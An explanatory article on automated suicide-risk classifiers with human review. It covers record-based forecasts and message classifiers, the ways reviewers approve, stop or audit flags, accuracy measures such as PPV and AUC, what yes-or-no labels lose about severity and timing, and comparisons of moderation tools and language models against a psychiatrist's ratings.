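# Automated Suicide-Risk Classifiers with Human Review: Thresholds, Responses and the Limits of Yes-or-No Labels

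## What does an automated suicide-risk classifier do, and where do people come in?

An automated suicide-risk classifier is a computer program that uses information about a person, or something the person has written, to calculate a risk score, often an estimated probability of suicide or a related outcome. When the score reaches a threshold that people set beforehand, the program raises a flag. Hospitals use these programs to choose which patients to talk to about suicide, and crisis lines use them to put the most urgent messages first. Social networks and AI chatbots use them mostly to show a helpline number or to notify a parent or friend. What happens after a flag depends on who sees it, if anyone does, and on what that person may do about it.

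### Forecasts from records, readings of messages

Some programs use the diagnoses, prescriptions and visits in health records to estimate the chance that a patient will attempt suicide, or die by suicide, within a set period. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has tested a model with a 30-day window, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own program. In a larger effort, researchers from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, built a model using data from about 20 million visits by three million patients. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes how three of those systems would use the model in their clinics.

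The other kind of program analyzes language, such as a text to a crisis line, a chat with an AI system or a forum post. It estimates whether the words express current suicidal thoughts or intent, without predicting what will happen within a set period. An early one sorted the queue at Crisis Text Line, a US service where people in distress exchange texts with volunteer counselors. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the service started in 2013 with a list of 50 words, chosen largely by instinct. Any of these words in the opening messages moved the texter to the top of the queue. The list raised false alarms over people who were denying suicidal thoughts and missed people who described danger in other words.

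Staff replaced the word list with a statistical model that measured how strongly each word or phrase was associated with high-risk conversations. It used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. Counselors supplied the labels by rating each texter's risk in a survey after the conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model gave 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. Chatbot applications now rely mainly on AI vendors' moderation services instead, but human ratings are still the standard for testing them. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), for example, tests such services against one psychiatrist's ratings of 516 forum posts.

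A forecast of whether someone will attempt suicide can differ from a reading of what they wrote, even when both are correct. Someone may write about suicidal thoughts tonight and never make an attempt, while someone else may have many risk factors on record and write nothing alarming. Forecasts can be checked against later events, but readings are checked against ratings of the messages, so their measured accuracy is only as reliable as those ratings. The word "detection" can also mislead, because vendors built moderation services to find content that breaks a platform's rules. Krishnan and colleagues point out that how much a text harms its readers is separate from how much danger its author is in.

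### What the systems look for

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when a person thinks of ending their life. Planning goes further and involves a particular method or time. The review *Suicidality and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* defines active ideation more narrowly, as thoughts that come with a plan and an intent to act on it. Under that definition, a person who thinks of suicide but has no plan does not have active ideation.

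Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without a wish to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when that wish is absent. *Definitions*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a suicide attempt as non-fatal, potentially injurious behavior with an intent to die, which might not result in injury. If someone takes steps toward an attempt but stops or is interrupted before any harm can begin, the Columbia classification, a coding scheme for research, lists this as a preparatory act. Suicide is death from self-directed injury with intent to die.

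The umbrella terms are used far less consistently. In the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, "suicidal behavior" covers preparations that stop short of an attempt, but researchers generally use it for attempts and deaths, as *Lost in Translation* documents. A 2026 review of adolescent research, *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior*, also includes ideation in the term.

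These differences carry over into the software because developers train each model on whichever outcome they can get data for. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans*, reviewed 32 studies. Eight predicted ideation alone, 13 predicted attempts and eight predicted deaths, over time windows ranging from the present moment to ten years. The therapy chatbot Ash uses a single yes-or-no label for both suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to instructions reproduced in *Beyond Simulations* (2026). The choice of outcome also affects how often a flag is followed by that outcome. About one in 23 people flagged by Vanderbilt's model later reported suicidal thoughts, whereas the trial registration *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide* gives a figure of one in 271 for attempts.

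Even a well-chosen outcome can be hard to identify in the data. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes models being built from nearly three million emergency visits in Catalonia, with separate forecasts for one, six and 12 months. Hospital coding there misses a good deal of self-harm, so the team adds cases from clinicians' dedicated register. It also counts injuries of undetermined intent and others that look like probable self-harm, so some of the events the models learn to predict may not be self-harm.

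### One patient, from record to response

In the trial that Stumbo and colleagues planned, software calculates a suicide-risk score for patients with appointments at behavioral health clinics. It does this without human involvement, using data that clinicians and billing staff entered during ordinary care. People choose the alert threshold before the visit, and the planners expected 4 to 5% of patients to score above it. When a patient does, the treating clinician sees an alert in the electronic record in the form of a risk indicator.

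People carry out every step after the alert. The clinics' usual routine begins with a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, whose ninth question asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-injury. A patient who answers "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" should get a full risk assessment, typically with the Columbia scale, an interview that grades suicidal thoughts and behavior by severity. The routine may end there if the patient skips the questionnaire, refuses it or denies such thoughts. The alert changes only this step, and the clinician is now supposed to go on to the Columbia interview as though the answer had been positive.

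The clinician chooses a response based on the interview and their own judgment. They may refer the patient to outpatient support or, if the danger is acute, send them to an emergency department or have them admitted to hospital. The model plays no part in that choice. Stumbo and colleagues stress this because clinicians and patients had said they feared coercive or inappropriate treatment. The clinician also has to deal with flagged patients who deny any acute risk, perhaps because they have lived with suicidal thoughts for years and already receive treatment for them. Other patients will worry the clinician although the model did not flag them.

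Systems with the same stages can use alerts differently. In the trial clinics, everyone should get a questionnaire, and an alert prompts extra assessments. The Catalan project's alerts are meant for emergency patients who came in about something other than self-harm, and only flagged patients would get the screening questions. Unflagged patients would get no further check, so the model's misses would matter more. The system is still a prototype, and López-Fernández and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether it helps real patients.

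### Approving, stopping, auditing

"Human in the loop" can refer to several different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by whether the system's output would still take effect if the person did nothing.

Baum and Laux compare a person who must approve each action to a gate, and a required sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine. ChatGPT's option for contacting a friend or relative works this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name someone for the company to notify. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small team of trained reviewers examines the situation and aims to finish within an hour. The company notifies the contact only if the reviewers share the concern, and the short notice includes none of the chat.

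When a person can only stop an automatic action, the action goes ahead if they don't respond. For example, a crisis service's software might send an outreach message ten minutes after a flag unless the duty worker cancels it. If the worker is busy, the message goes out, whereas under a rule requiring approval, the flagged person would be left waiting. The choice between the two arrangements therefore partly determines whether an understaffed night shift makes unneeded contacts or misses needed ones.

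An auditor reviews logs or samples and adjusts the system, which can improve later decisions but not those already made. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai, and a flag triggers a banner with helplines. The classifier also flags fiction that centers on suicide. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates the system, and describes no reviewer between a flag and its banner. Instagram's notices to parents work similarly but have much more serious consequences. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), parents who use the app's supervision tools get a message when their teenager tries to search for suicide or self-harm terms a few times within a short period. Meta's staff chose that threshold with outside advisers, accepted that some notices would go out without real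 cause, and promised to keep monitoring the results. The parent decides how to respond, but only after the notice has disclosed the searches.

One product can mix these arrangements, so it helps to consider each action separately. In the trial clinics, the alert appears on the clinician's screen without anyone's approval, but assessment or treatment follows only if the clinician acts. Before the reviewers have looked at anything, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact.

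A reviewer who can step in before an output takes effect has the best chance of preventing harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, focuses on this kind of reviewer. It also cautions that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions. A reviewer who accepts every flag because the computer raised it approves each action without judging whether it is warranted.

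### Measuring accuracy

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the usual measures. Of 10,000 patients, 100 will attempt suicide during the period a model covers. The model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. That is somewhat above the 0.6% that Stumbo and colleagues expected within 90 days of a visit. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, here 50 of 100. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900.

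Both of those start from what will happen to the patient, which the clinician does not know. The clinician knows only that there is a flag, and the measure for that position is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 50 of 545, about 9%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

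With these numbers, the share of flags that are correct is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0495), or about 9%. False flags outnumber correct ones by about ten to one, even though the model wrongly flags only 5% of the people who will make no attempt, because there are 99 times as many of them as people who will. Still, a flagged person is about nine times as likely to make an attempt as the average person screened.

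Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless for rare outcomes. The model in the table scores 94.6%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 99%. Crisis Text Line reported 90.2% for its model, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of texters were at imminent risk. For message classifiers, the columns of the table would usually hold a human rater's verdict on the text rather than a later outcome. Sensitivity is then the share of texts the rater judged concerning that the program also caught, and it doesn't directly measure how well the program predicts later attempts.

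Calibration is how closely a model's risk scores, before any threshold turns them into flags, match the actual rate of attempts. Suppose a model estimates a 4% chance of a suicide attempt for each of 500 patients. If about 20 of them make an attempt, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only five do, a clinician who took the scores at face value would overestimate these patients' risk fourfold.

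The area under the curve (AUC), also called the C-statistic, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Lowering the threshold catches more of those who will attempt suicide but also flags more of those who will not. The curve shows this tradeoff by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The Mental Health Research Network's models have AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

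The AUC depends only on rank order, so quadrupling every probability in the calibration example would not change it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a model can have a high AUC and a PPV below 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers reported the AUC more often than any other measure, typically at 0.80 to 0.85, and that many studies left out the PPV, which clinicians need in order to know how often a flag is right.

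## What is lost when suicide risk is recorded as yes or no?

A yes-or-no label leaves out how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are, when they occur, and how firm the evidence for them is. What "yes" means also depends on what the developers counted as a case. Some of this loss is harmless, because a clinic must eventually decide whether to act, but some of it affects which response a person gets.

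### Severity and response

The Columbia scale, which clinicians in the planned trial would use after an alert, divides suicidal ideation into five levels. The lowest is a wish to be dead. The next three are thoughts of killing oneself with no method in mind, thoughts that include a method, and thoughts with some intention of acting on them. The highest is a worked-out plan that the person intends to carry out. A separate part of the interview covers behavior, from preparations and interrupted attempts to actual attempts.

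A yes-or-no result needs a cutoff somewhere on this ladder. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) puts it at the third step. According to *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025), the VA's Columbia screen is positive if a patient has thought in the past month about how they would attempt suicide, or has shown suicidal behavior in the past three months. A patient who wishes to be dead every day but has not thought of a method or shown recent suicidal behavior screens negative.

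The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, has a lower threshold than the Columbia screen. *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* reports that 142,632 VA outpatients gave a positive answer to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-injury in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 80,226 then screened negative on the Columbia, 17,000 screened positive, and the rest did not get the Columbia screen. A patient can correctly screen positive on the PHQ-9 question and negative on the Columbia because the two cover different degrees of suicide risk.

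What a clinician should do depends on the degree of risk. Krishnan and colleagues sort forum posts into four levels adapted from the Columbia scale and specify the appropriate response to each.

| Level | What the post contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Concern for someone else, shared resources or a general mention of suicide, with no clear sign of personal risk | Make sure resources are available |
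| Ideation | Passive suicidal thoughts, hopelessness or marked distress, without a plan | Talk with the person, make a safety plan and schedule follow-up |
| Behavior | Active thoughts together with a possible method, access to means or growing urgency | Evaluate promptly, counsel on reducing access to means and consider more intensive care |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye or other signs of immediate danger | Treat as a psychiatric emergency |

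A safety plan is a short written plan, made with the patient, for coping and getting help in a crisis. It suits someone at the second level, who may find an emergency evaluation frightening and unnecessary. Someone at the fourth level needs far more than a safety plan and an appointment the following week. A service that knows only that a post is "positive" has to give both people the same response or redo the assessment.

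A reviewer who saw only the name of a level could easily misunderstand it. Someone who has thought about a method but done nothing is at the "Behavior" level here, whereas the Columbia scale would class this as ideation. "Attempt" includes people who have written a note but have not made an attempt.

### Changes within hours

Severity also changes, often faster than anyone updates a record. Researchers study this with ecological momentary assessment, in which participants answer short questions on their phones several times a day. In *Don't Miss the Moment*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022) found 23 such studies of suicidal thoughts and behavior.

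One of the best-known studies, *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017), followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. Four times a day for 28 days, at intervals of four to eight hours, they were asked to rate how strongly they wanted to kill themselves at that moment, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. Of their ratings, 29% differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation of that person's own ratings, and 94% of participants had at least one change that large. When the team repeated the study with 36 psychiatric inpatients, 28% of ratings shifted that much, and every patient had at least one such shift.

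These percentages do not show how large the changes were, because one standard deviation is a small change for someone whose ratings hardly vary. Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, also measured changes in points on a fixed scale. They prompted 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week and scored their suicidal ideation from 4 to 20. A typical change from one rating to the next was just under three points. About 14% of changes were more than four points, and about 2% were more than eight. Some of the teenagers reported no change all week. The hospitals excluded patients at acute risk, so the most unstable cases may be missing.

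Shorter gaps between prompts reveal faster changes. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues monitored 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and sometimes prompted them every ten minutes for an hour. They concluded that suicidal thinking changes rapidly, and other researchers cite their work as evidence of shifts within minutes. Group averages can hide these individual changes. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* reports that average ideation stays fairly stable after discharge, while individual patients follow very different courses.

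A "yes" or "no" recorded at a morning appointment may therefore be out of date by the evening. The teenagers in the German study reported slightly more active ideation in the evening than during the day, when most clinics are open, although Kleiman and colleagues found no steady trend over the day in adults. The next change is also hard to predict from current information. In both of the 2017 samples, hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell with ideation, but neither helped predict the next ideation rating once the researchers took the person's current ideation into account.

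Forecasts from health records usually cover much longer periods. According to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, a 2017 review of 50 years of research found that only 1% of predictive analyses used a window of less than 30 days. A flag from a one-year model does not show when during that year the risk is highest. The phone studies cannot provide this information on their own because they track suicidal thoughts rather than attempts.

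### Just above and just below the line

Suppose a clinic sets its threshold at an estimated 4% chance of a suicide attempt. A patient at 4.1% is flagged and a patient at 3.9% is not, though no model is precise enough to tell them apart. The patient at 4.1% also gets the same flag as a patient at 30%, so the label doesn't show that the second patient's estimated risk is much higher.

One remedy is to let the software leave a text unlabelled. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a chain of three language-model agents, each of which can label a text safe or unsafe, or pass it on. The system gives a model the same prompt many times and accepts an answer only when it is clearly the most frequent. If none of the three agents labels the text, it goes to a clinician.

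The system's mathematical guarantee is only that, with high probability, it will not reject the answer the model would give most often. If that answer is wrong, repeating the question only makes the system more confident in the error. This fits the results on 161 chatbot responses with human labels. Repeating the question, rather than asking it once, reduced the share of safe texts wrongly flagged from 15.9% to 9.5%, or from about seven texts to four, but the share of unsafe texts missed stayed at about 28%. Consistency is worth reporting to a reviewer, but not as the probability that the answer is right.

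### What the developers counted as a "yes"

Karnam and Joshi blame many of those misses on the labels. Several of the texts labeled "unsafe" were chatbot replies that appropriately refused a request. A classifier's "yes" can only mean what its developers' labels meant, and those labels come from very different sources.

Some yes-or-no labels record deaths, but developers still have to decide which deaths to include. The VA study counts deaths that a death certificate attributes to suicide. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2026) also includes deaths of undetermined intent, so the same death could be a "yes" in one project and a "no" in the other.

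Other labels record a rater's opinion of a text. The rater may judge a single post or everything the user has written, and the two judgments can differ. For example, a user whose posts are usually calm may write an alarming one, or someone who described an attempt last week may write a post that seems ordinary by itself.

The easiest labels to produce are based only on where a post appeared. For a second test, Karnam and Joshi took 250 Reddit posts, 50 from each of five forums. They labeled every post from SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, as unsafe. They labeled every post from the other four forums, which cover depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and emotional support, as safe. Every working version of their system appeared to raise false alarms on about 23% of the posts labeled safe.

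Many of these flags may not have been false alarms. People on a depression forum also write about wanting to die, and a classifier that flags those posts is marked wrong. Karnam and Joshi give this as the likely explanation, but no clinician rated the posts to check how many flags were justified. They did read the five SuicideWatch posts that every version had "missed". Two of the writers explicitly denied any intention of suicide, a third was asking how to help someone else, and the other two expressed distress only indirectly. At least three of the five supposed misses were therefore reasonable classifications of the text.

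A sample of SuicideWatch posts collected by Krishnan and colleagues also supports this. Their psychiatrist found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of 516 posts, about a quarter. Labeling by forum would have marked all 127 as unsafe. The sample was not random, so this share is not an estimate for the whole forum.

### A test on 516 posts

The same 516 posts provide the most direct test of how much information about severity a moderation tool can recover. The researchers copied the posts by hand during one week in May 2026. As the collection grew, they favored posts that seemed to belong to the scarcer severity levels. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist at McLean Hospital and a member of the team, then rated 127 posts as Indicator, 54 as Ideation, 123 as Behavior and 212 as Attempt.

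OpenAI's moderation tool gives each text several scores for self-harm content but no severity level, so the researchers divided the scores into four bands, choosing the boundaries by eye from how the scores were distributed across the rated posts. They compared the tool with general-purpose language models. Kim wrote the models' prompt, which defined the four levels and explained what a clinician considers, such as whether suicidal thoughts are passive or active and whether the writer has access to means.

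Several measures are needed to make sense of the results:

- **F1** combines precision and recall, which are other names for PPV and sensitivity, calculated here for each level separately. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- **Macro F1** is the plain average of the four F1 scores, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts.
- **Weighted kappa** measures agreement on an ordered scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each error weighted by the square of its distance. An error of three levels therefore counts nine times as much as an error of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.
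- **Adjacent accuracy** is the share of posts that the program places at the right level or one level away.
- **High-risk F1** merges the lower two levels and the upper two, and then measures how well the program finds the severe half.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted kappa | Adjacent accuracy | High-risk F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
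| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with clinical prompt | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.888 | 0.836 |

On the two-way split, the moderation tool did slightly better than the best prompted model. With four risk levels it did much worse, with a macro F1 of 0.395 against 0.562. Its main error was rating posts too high, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts that it put at the Attempt level. If a crisis team relied on it, people who needed a conversation and a safety plan would join the queue for emergencies.

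A two-way score can also depend heavily on the mix of cases. Almost two thirds of the posts were in the upper two levels, so a program that called every post severe would score about 0.79, only about 0.07 below the figure of 0.860. It would also beat several of the prompted models, including GPT-4o at 0.724. The researchers also tested 405 single sentences written by a clinician, of which only a third were severe. On these, the moderation tool's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, while calling everything severe would have scored 0.50.

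All the prompted models did worst on Ideation, where the highest F1 was 0.324. Passive suicidal thoughts overlap with general despair, and a single post often doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. Even when instructed to choose the higher level when the level was unclear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts. Its macro F1 was better than the moderation tool's, but a service that relied on its labels and reserved the emergency response for the top level would have given most of those writers a lesser response.

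Newer or larger models were no better at this. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.505, both below the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 to 0.435, though the same instruction improved its accuracy on the short sentences.

The comparison favors the prompted models because Kim wrote both the definitions of the levels and the prompt, and rated every post. He finished the definitions and the prompt before rating any posts, so he could not fit them to his ratings, but a model that follows his prompt still has an advantage in predicting those ratings. Two other psychiatrists from his department also rated 20 of the posts. The three never differed by more than one level, and each pair had a weighted kappa of at least 0.938. This suggests that other clinicians can apply the definitions, but 20 posts is a small sample, and Kim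 alone rated the other 496.

The design also does not establish what caused the gap, because the moderation tool and the prompted models were built for different purposes as well as given different instructions. To isolate the effect of the clinical definitions, the researchers would have to run the same models on these posts with a prompt that contains no definitions, which they have not done. Better-chosen boundaries might also have raised the moderation tool's score. The results show how closely software can reproduce a psychiatrist's grading of a text, but not whether people at the higher levels were more likely to die, because nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts.

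### The case for a simple cut-off

Yes-or-no labels have a reasonable defense. However finely a scale divides patients, someone must still decide whether to act, for example by calling the patient tonight. A four-level scale has three cut-offs instead of one, and some patients will fall just above or below each of them. If the extra levels don't help clinicians better predict who will die, they may only make the assessment look more precise than it is. Some clinical guidelines advise against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk.

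The VA offers a large test of whether levels carry such information. After a positive Columbia screen, and sometimes without one, a VA clinician completes a full evaluation and rates the patient's acute and chronic risk separately as low, intermediate or high. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* explains that a VA table links these levels to treatment recommendations. Saulnier and colleagues matched 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients to later death records.

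Suicide rates did rise with the rated level of risk. Suicide within a year followed about 2.1 of every 1,000 evaluations with a low acute rating, 4.4 with an intermediate one and 5.8 with a high one. Within 30 days, patients with a high acute rating died by suicide at 3.2 times the rate of those with a low one. For chronic risk, the ratio was 3.8. If the VA had recorded only "high" or "not high", it would have merged the intermediate group with the low group, even though the intermediate group's one-year rate was about twice as high. More levels can therefore add some information about outcomes.

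The ratings added far too little information to make a low rating reassuring. Half of the 791 evaluations followed by suicide within a year gave a low acute rating. Of the 385 people who died, 133 had at least one evaluation that rated them low risk on both scales. Most patients are rated low risk, so even a small suicide rate among them results in many deaths.

When Saulnier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's background, diagnoses and individual answers in the evaluation, no clinician rating had a clear association with suicide within 30 days. For high acute risk, the ratio fell to 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 2.35). Over a year, a high chronic rating was still associated with a 74% higher suicide rate than a low one. Clinicians use those same answers to choose a level, so the adjusted analysis measures what the level adds for someone who already has the whole evaluation,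 including whether the patient has suicidal thoughts or access to a firearm. The level may still be informative to a colleague who sees nothing else.

Treatment makes both sets of figures harder to interpret. Patients with a high rating were more likely to get intensive treatment, perhaps in a hospital where they had little access to lethal means. If that treatment saved lives, the high group's death rate understates the danger its members were in, and the clinicians' judgment was better than it appears.

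Cut-offs would be easier to justify if suicidal people formed a distinct category, as pregnant people do. A good threshold would then mark the category's boundary. Most current theories instead place suicide risk on a continuum from passive thoughts through active thoughts and planning to an attempt, according to *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality*, which criticizes them for relying on a handful of risk factors. These theories assume the continuum, so they do not show that it exists. The rapid changes in the phone studies fit poorly with a steady progression from one stage to the next, but they do not rule out a separate high-risk state that people enter and leave within hours. Even if such a state exists, a threshold chosen to suit a clinic's staffing would match its boundary only by chance.

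### Reporting a probability

Another option is to give the clinician the estimated risk itself. OxMIS2, from Yu and colleagues, does this for people with severe mental illness, using one calculator for schizophrenia and related disorders and another for bipolar disorder. Each estimates the chance of suicide within 12 months of a hospital admission or specialist visit.

The calculators were developed from Swedish national registers, with 48,373 people in the schizophrenia group and 61,684 in the bipolar group. Within a year, 0.9% of the schizophrenia group and 0.6% of the bipolar group had died by suicide. The calculators use logistic regression, which adds up a patient's weighted risk factors and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*). The schizophrenia model has 11 factors and the bipolar model has nine, including sex, earlier self-harm and a psychiatric admission in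 the past year.

The team then applied both models to patients in Finland. The AUC was 0.68 for schizophrenia and 0.77 for bipolar disorder, so the models ranked patients by risk moderately to well. Calibration matters at least as much for a tool that reports probabilities, and for most patients the predicted and actual risks were close. Both models tended to overestimate risk when the predicted risk was above about 3%, but fewer than 2% of the Finnish patients had predictions that high.

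The bipolar model greatly overestimated the highest risks. About one in 50 patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more died by suicide, whereas an accurate forecast would mean at least one in 20. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the displayed risk at 5%. This avoids false precision but hides the differences between patients whose predicted risk is above the cap.

Below the cap, patients at 1.9% and 2.1% risk get nearly identical figures, as they should. Each service can then decide what level of risk justifies a particular step, with a lower threshold for an extra appointment than for something more intrusive. If the clinician lacks some of the information, the calculator shows a range instead of a single number.

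Replacing a yes-or-no label with a probability helps more with the arbitrary cutoff than with the other problems. The registers contain no information about current suicidal thoughts, hopelessness or a recent crisis, so the estimate doesn't change if a patient discloses a plan this afternoon. It also covers a 12-month period, so it can't show whether the patient is in more danger tonight than last night. Yu and colleagues intend the tool to supplement a clinician's assessment, and they leave the question of whether it improves decisions or patients' outcomes to later research.

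### What a flag should carry

A flag could be more useful to a reviewer if it also gave the severity, the time frame, the supporting evidence and the uncertainty. Software can already supply much of this. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes a competition in which programs must assign a Reddit post to one of four Columbia-based levels, quote the phrases that support the choice, and identify which of 24 risk and protective factors are present, such as hopelessness or social support.

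Li and colleagues trained a model on posts from the competition and reached a macro F1 of 0.82 on the four levels. This is far above the 0.562 in the test on 516 posts, but that test used different posts and labels, and Li's model had learned from examples labeled in the same way as its test posts. Their system can only quote the post's exact words as evidence, so it cannot invent a quotation. But it chooses the level after reading the whole post, so the phrases it displays may not be the ones that determined the result. A reviewer can use these phrases to check the flag quickly, but should still read the message.

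For a text to a crisis line, a fuller flag might report active thoughts with a method but no stated intent, in a message written at 11:40 this evening. It would highlight the two sentences that support this rating and note that the software nearly assigned the next level up. For a forecast from health records, the flag might give a 1.5% chance of suicide within 12 months, with a range from 0.9% to 2.4% because the family history is missing. It would list last year's admission and an earlier episode of self-harm as the main reasons. It would also state that the records contain nothing about the patient's current thoughts, so the clinician would have to ask about them.

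## How much does a flag say about the person flagged?

When a typical forecasting model flags someone, their odds of suicide or self-harm are about ten times the average for the group screened. That average is usually so low that most flagged people will not harm themselves or die by suicide within the forecast period. Not being flagged is even less informative, because it lowers the odds by only about 40%.

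### From base rate to risk

Odds compare the number of people who have an outcome with the number who don't. If 2 of every 100 patients will die by suicide within a year, the odds are 2 to 98. A model flags a share of the 2 equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the 98 equal to one minus its specificity. Among the people it flags, the odds are therefore

odds after a flag = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)].

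The second bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the model is to flag someone who will have the outcome than someone who won't. This formula is equivalent to the earlier one for PPV, but it puts the population's contribution in the first bracket and the model's in the second. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

The hypothetical model from the first section has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10. A flag from it changes odds of 2 to 98 into 20 to 98, a probability of 20 ÷ 118, or about 17%. The table applies the same ratio to five one-year base rates that *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took from earlier research.

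| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5 to 995 | 50 to 995 | 5% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 65 to 935 | 650 to 935 | 41% |
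| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% |

The higher figures are probably too favorable because clinicians often need a forecast for the next few days or weeks, and fewer people have the outcome in that time. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV would be 30% over four weeks, compared with 58% over a year.

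The likelihood ratio can also fall when a model is applied to a high-risk group. Past self-harm is a strong predictor in the general population, but it can't distinguish between patients who have all harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues list two studies that forecast suicide only among such patients, with ratios of 1.8 and 4.1. Both used lower thresholds than the model in the table, which also reduces the ratio, so the choice of patients may explain only part of the drop. At a ratio of 4.1, the 17% in the table would be about 8%.

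### What 53 studies found

Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine-learning models. The studies were published up to April 2025 and covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The reviewers counted only deaths and self-harm treated in hospital, leaving out suicidal thoughts and self-reported attempts. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores. They calculated the PPVs from one-year base rates of 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for the two combined.

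| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The suicide figures are uncertain. The likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 21.9, which puts the PPV between 3% and 14%.

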